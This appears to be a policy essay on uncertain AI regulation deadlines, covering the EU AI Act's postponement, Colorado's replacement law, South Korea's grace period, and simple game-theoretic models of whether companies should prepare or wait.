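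OpenAI disclosed the attack although the state said the company had no duty to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. This supports the view that laboratories will share bad news without a rule. But KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website in a May incident that the company had not disclosed, and Bonta's complaint accuses it of still withholding details of the full set of incidents. Voluntary disclosure seems to have worked best when the victim already knew about the incident.

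Companies' comments about one another show the effect of competition most clearly. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that OpenAI's pause had not reduced the need for government intervention, because only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. This is one person's opinion, but it matches the reasons Anthropic gave for revising its policy.

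OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Cynics noted that the request also advertised how powerful its unreleased models were. Unlike a voluntary pause, such a duty would also bind OpenAI's rivals. The company did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the law stayed the same.

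## Planning for deadlines that keep moving

A company that sells software for sorting job applications may need a year or more to prepare for a new law, so it has to start while lawmakers can still change the date. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier. A company that had prepared on schedule would have done nearly all the work before it knew for certain that it had another sixteen months.

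### Decisions before a deadline

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it) must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and run a quality management system. Before sale, the system also needs a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. Providers can do this assessment themselves for many systems, but some biometric systems and some regulated products need an outside assessor.

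The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) lists classification, supplier engagement, documentation, testing and budgets as work to plan well in advance. Classification comes first because it determines which duties a company has. Suppliers can cause delays later, since a developer that builds on someone else's model can't document it until the supplier provides the details.

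A compliance team also has to judge how much of its work would still be useful if the rules changed. Little of it is wasted when only the deadline moves back, but a lot can be if a duty is rewritten. The table is a rough guide.

| Work | If only the date moves | If lawmakers rewrite the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of AI systems and their uses | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
| Supplier contracts that give access to technical details | Keep their value | Keep most of it |
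| Bias tests | Need repeating for new versions | Still useful under discrimination law |
| Documentation in the AI Act's format | Needs updating | May lose much of its value |
| Outside assessment | May need repeating if the design changes | May lose all its value |

Promises to customers are harder to undo. Suppose a vendor signed a contract in January 2026 promising that its hiring software would meet the high-risk requirements by 2 August. Lawmakers later moved the legal deadline, but the date in the contract did not change. If the vendor had promised to comply "from the date the requirements apply", its obligation would have moved with the legal deadline, but its customer would have had to plan without knowing when the compliant software would arrive.

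### How the EU's date moved

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. Slides published by the Council of the EU put the second deadline in August 2026, which fits the original start of the high-risk requirements better. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, on 30 July 2026. The others were still in development in October.

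These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission lists one in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Without a listed standard, a company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" testing or data quality means, and a regulator may disagree.

Governments were late too. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline for naming national authorities, only 9 of the 27 member states had named both kinds the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Another 12 had partly done so and 6 had named none. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law named the authorities in 2025. But the newspaper B.T. reported a year later that Denmark had none, although its headline was about a missing route for complaints.

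In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the requirements to the missing standards and guidance. Once it confirmed that enough of these were available, companies would have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in regulated products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The requirements would have started by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, even if the standards and guidance were still missing. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty.

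The final regulation made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed ones. The European Parliament and Council set 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They wrote that they wanted "to avoid further delays".

They also clarified an exemption that gives companies a reason to launch early. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply, it can keep selling the same system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The exemption helps most with a stable product, such as a simple credit-scoring formula, and much less with software that gets a new AI model every few months. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Modulos, which sells AI compliance software.

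### Arguments over the delay

DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) presents the technology industry's argument that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and authorities. That claim is too strong for companies that can assess their own systems, because the standards are voluntary. It is more accurate for systems that need an outside assessor, because a national authority must first approve the assessor.

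Opponents of the delay worried about the people affected by the systems and about what the delay would encourage. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that the delay would harm consumers, for example when a biased model denied them a loan. Some existing protections still applied, including the right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice had strengthened in its credit-scoring cases. But these mostly help people after a bad decision, whereas the high-risk requirements should prevent some bad decisions.

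*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the change emboldens industry lobbying and sets a precedent for reopening other digital laws. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also objects, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels gave itself more time without fixing this.

The practical case for some delay was strong by the spring of 2026, because nobody could have written the missing standards by August. But lawmakers' approach is also open to strong criticism, because they combined the postponement with other amendments, including a new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. Finland had warned that such additions could slow the law down and reduce predictability, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). If lawmakers had passed a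 separate law on the dates alone, companies could have known the new deadlines months earlier.

### What firms did while they waited

From November 2025 to July 2026, companies had a legal deadline that the Commission wanted to postpone. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written as negotiations between the EU institutions began, A&O Shearman told clients to keep planning for August 2026, though it expected the later dates to survive. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time when it came. From August, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

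There seems to be no published count of how many companies paused their work, carried on, or had already finished. Relief at the delay is consistent with all three. A bank that had spent nothing would welcome it, and so would one that had spent heavily but was still behind.

The companies that prepared earliest probably lost least from the delay itself, because the main requirements stayed the same. They lost more where lawmakers changed what the rules require. Machinery makers, for example, will now meet AI requirements through the EU's machinery law, and most of the AI Act will not apply to them directly. Their existing risk analysis is still useful, but they may have to reorganise the paperwork.

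### Why delay can feed itself

A simple game shows how companies' expectations can cause a postponement. Suppose preparing for a rule costs each company €1 million, and a company that is unready when the rule applies loses €3 million through fines, lost sales and rushed work. The regulator postpones the rule if most companies are unready.

| | Date holds | Regulator postpones |
| --- | --- | --- |
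| Company prepares | Costs 1 | Costs 1 |
| Company waits | Costs 3 | Costs 0 |

If the chance that the date holds is p, waiting costs 3p on average. Preparing costs 1 whether or not the date holds, so a company prepares only if p is greater than one third.

Two outcomes are then stable. If companies all expect the others to prepare, they expect the date to hold and prepare too. If they all expect the others to wait, they expect a postponement and save their money. No company can move the group from one outcome to the other by itself, because its readiness hardly affects what most companies do. The costs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on what companies expect of each other.

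A regulator can prevent the second outcome without being completely rigid. Suppose companies believe there is a 40 percent chance that the regulator will keep the deadline even if most of them are unready. Waiting then costs 1.2 on average even when everyone else waits, so each company prepares. Most end up ready, so the regulator never has to enforce the rule against an unprepared industry.

Preparation is also more attractive if some of it remains useful after a postponement. Let s be the share of the cost that keeps its value. A company should then prepare if:

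p > (1 − s) ÷ (3 − s)

The chance that the date holds needs to be only 20 percent if half the work keeps its value, and about 9 percent if four fifths does. A&O Shearman's advice to keep planning for August 2026 was therefore sensible for compiling a list of AI systems. It was much less sensible for commissioning an outside assessment that the company might have to repeat, since by late March Parliament and the national governments had each agreed a position on the change.

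The game leaves out the main official reason for the EU's delay. Lawmakers blamed delays in setting standards and naming authorities more than unprepared companies. But national governments faced a similar choice. Naming an authority takes money and legislation, so a government that expected a postponement had less reason to hurry, and its lateness then became part of the case for postponing.

### Promises that governments later want to break

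*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the underlying problem. Governments often announce a policy to influence what people do, then have a reason to abandon it once people have acted. In one of the paper's examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. People who believe this build elsewhere, but people who expect the government to relent build on the plain anyway. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the better choice, so the government builds the dams.

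A regulator that sets a deadline for an AI rule wants companies to believe the date so that they prepare. If they haven't prepared when it arrives, enforcing the rule could force useful products off the market, so postponing looks better even to a regulator that meant to keep the date. Companies that understand this take the deadline less seriously from the start.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best option at each moment. The AI Act's dates were set in a statute that only Parliament and the Council could change, yet the dates still moved. The amendment could make the new dates more believable by removing excuses for missing them, since it requires the Commission to publish guidance on several of the duties. But the guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale isn't due until 2 September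 2027, three months before the first group of requirements applies. If it arrives late, companies will have the same complaint as before.

Governments can have good reasons to postpone a deadline. Keeping a date that nobody can meet would punish companies for other people's delays, and a regulator that learns its rule is faulty ought to correct it. But companies can't easily tell a necessary postponement from a convenient one, so both make them trust the next date less.

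### Readiness surveys

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026*, cites an April report by Vision Compliance that found 78 percent of enterprises unprepared for the Act. Mills gives no sample size and doesn't explain how Vision Compliance chose the companies or defined "unprepared". Judging by its name, Vision Compliance probably sells compliance services. The article also treats the high-risk requirements as having begun on 2 August, although lawmakers had adopted the postponement four weeks earlier.

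The figure is too weak to show how many companies were ready. No survey in April could have measured readiness against the Act's technical standards, because none existed yet. A company could truthfully report in a survey that it had listed its AI systems and assigned someone to the work, and still be far from compliant.

Law firms and software vendors profit when companies prepare early, so they have a reason to publicize low readiness. But these figures could discourage preparation, because in the game, a company that learns that 78 percent of its competitors are unready should expect a postponement and wait. Lobbyists may also quote the figures to argue for a postponement.

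### Colorado's repeated changes

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, carry out annual impact assessments and maintain risk management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to start in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes in 2025, and a special session that year only moved the start date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

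Colorado's AI Act never took effect. xAI challenged it in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated technology used in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also drops the impact assessments and risk programmes. Companies must instead notify people, keep records and offer human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

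An employer that had put in place everything the 2024 law required therefore lost much more than a European company that had prepared for August 2026. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised employers to shift their planning to the new duties. Their lists of AI tools would have helped, but Colorado no longer required their annual assessments. A company that also operated in Europe might have been able to reuse some of the analysis there.

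Companies had reason to expect this, because the governor asked for changes on the day he signed the law. A deadline can be unreliable because the authorities aren't ready, as in Europe, or because politicians don't want the law they have. Companies have a better reason to wait in the second case.

The new date may be firmer. Compliance Hub Wiki points out that the legislature doesn't reconvene until 11 January 2027, ten days after the law starts, so it can't postpone the law in its ordinary session. This resembles the commitment Kydland and Prescott had in mind, although the governor could still call a special session.

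According to LawFuel, the court's halt on enforcement also covers the new law. Once the state finishes writing detailed rules, xAI has up to 28 days to request a longer block, and the halt lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The law could therefore take effect in January and be dormant from its first day. LawFuel still advises companies to assume the January date holds and build to the statute's text. That is prudent for notices and records, which cost little, but the details of larger changes may depend on rules the attorney general has yet to finish.

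### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea kept the start date of its AI Basic Act but postponed the penalties. The act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. They must also label AI output that people could mistake for real. The fine for failing to label generative AI can reach 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

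The government's preparations during 2025 were also insufficient, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Only on 12 November 2025, ten weeks before the Act took effect, did the Ministry of Science and ICT open for public comment the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, which filled in the details. The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. It will also put off investigations during 2026 in all but exceptional cases, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

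Deferring investigations may matter more than deferring fines. Even without a fine, an investigated company learns whether the ministry thinks it is breaking the law, and the public may learn too. Without investigations, many breaches will go unseen, like those of New York's employers. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

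In the deadline game, this amounts to lowering the cost of being unready. If that cost falls from 3 to 0.5 during the first year, a company that cares only about money won't spend 1 to prepare, even if it is certain the date will hold. But the ministry kept its date, so it didn't make the next one less credible. The duties are in force, so companies can learn from applying them, and customers can insist on compliance in contracts. The EU tried a similar arrangement with its duties on general-purpose models.

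Companies in South Korea could reasonably expect the law to survive and the first year to carry little or no risk of fines. They couldn't tell when this grace period would end, because it was set at "at least one year", which meant only that it would end no earlier than January 2027. A company that needs six months to label its output properly can't safely wait for the end date to be announced, unless it is willing to risk a fairly small fine.

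### The federal effort against state laws

American companies have to consider whether state AI laws will survive. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them. He criticized Colorado's law in particular.

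An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress had already shown some reluctance to step in. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding those state laws.

The federal pressure may still have mattered in Colorado. Enterprise DNA writes that legislators replaced the law rather than defend it through years of litigation. But they had been trying to change it since 2025, before the order and the lawsuit, so the Justice Department's actions can't fully explain the replacement. A lawsuit can more easily influence legislators who already doubt their law than those committed to it.

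California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 despite the order, and New York and Illinois have their own laws. A company that stopped preparing in December 2025 because it expected Washington to remove these duties would have made an expensive mistake in California. LawFuel considers it an open question whether Colorado's new law could survive a federal challenge. Companies therefore have a reason to delay costly work if only one state requires it and that state's law is vulnerable, but they have little reason to ignore duties that several states share.

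### Three ways to plan

Most published accounts of planning strategies come from advisers, who describe what companies should do rather than what companies have done. The strategies fall roughly into three groups: preparing for the strictest law, building only what several laws all require, and waiting.

The EU's high-risk requirements and Colorado's new law both depend on a company knowing where it uses AI, keeping records and letting a person review what the system does. South Korea and Colorado both require companies to tell people about AI. Colorado's new law doesn't require a list of AI systems, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon suggests keeping one because a company can't send the right notices without it.

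We can extend the earlier game to compare the strategies. Suppose the shared work accounts for 0.4 of the full cost of 1. If the date holds and a company has done the shared work but not finished the rest, it loses 1.2 instead of 3.

| Chance that the date holds | Meet the strictest law | Build the shared part | Wait | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.30 | Wait |
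| 40% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.20 | Build the shared part |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.24 | 2.10 | Meet the strictest law |

With these numbers, waiting is cheapest if the chance is below about 22 percent, and full preparation is cheapest above 50 percent. If another law already requires the shared part, waiting saves nothing on it, and the only choice left is when to do the rest.

Meeting the strictest law also makes sense for a company that sells one product everywhere, since maintaining several versions can cost more than the extra compliance. But the strictest law may be the least stable. Colorado's 2024 act was among the most demanding in the United States, and a company that used it as a national template would have built to a standard that no longer exists.

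Some European companies have specific reasons to delay part of the work. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has to produce a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, so a start-up that writes the full version now may do more than it needs to. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law makes some of the AI Act's requirements unnecessary. A maker of medical devices could sensibly postpone work that overlaps with device law until then, but this is no reason to delay identifying which of its products contain high-risk AI.

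For most other companies, waiting for a second EU delay looks unwise. Even if none of their preparation kept its value, waiting would make sense only if they put the chance of another postponement above two thirds, and nothing so far justifies that much confidence. Lawmakers have publicly committed to avoiding further delays, and the first standard has been published. The main reason to doubt that the deadline will hold is that the remaining standards have not.

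The first postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. A company could do the reusable work now and decide about the rest in the spring, provided it could finish the remaining work in eight months. If the Commission had proposed nothing by then, a delay would be less likely but still possible, because EU lawmakers can move faster when they change only a date. In 2025 they postponed new rules on corporate sustainability reporting about seven weeks after the Commission proposed the delay.
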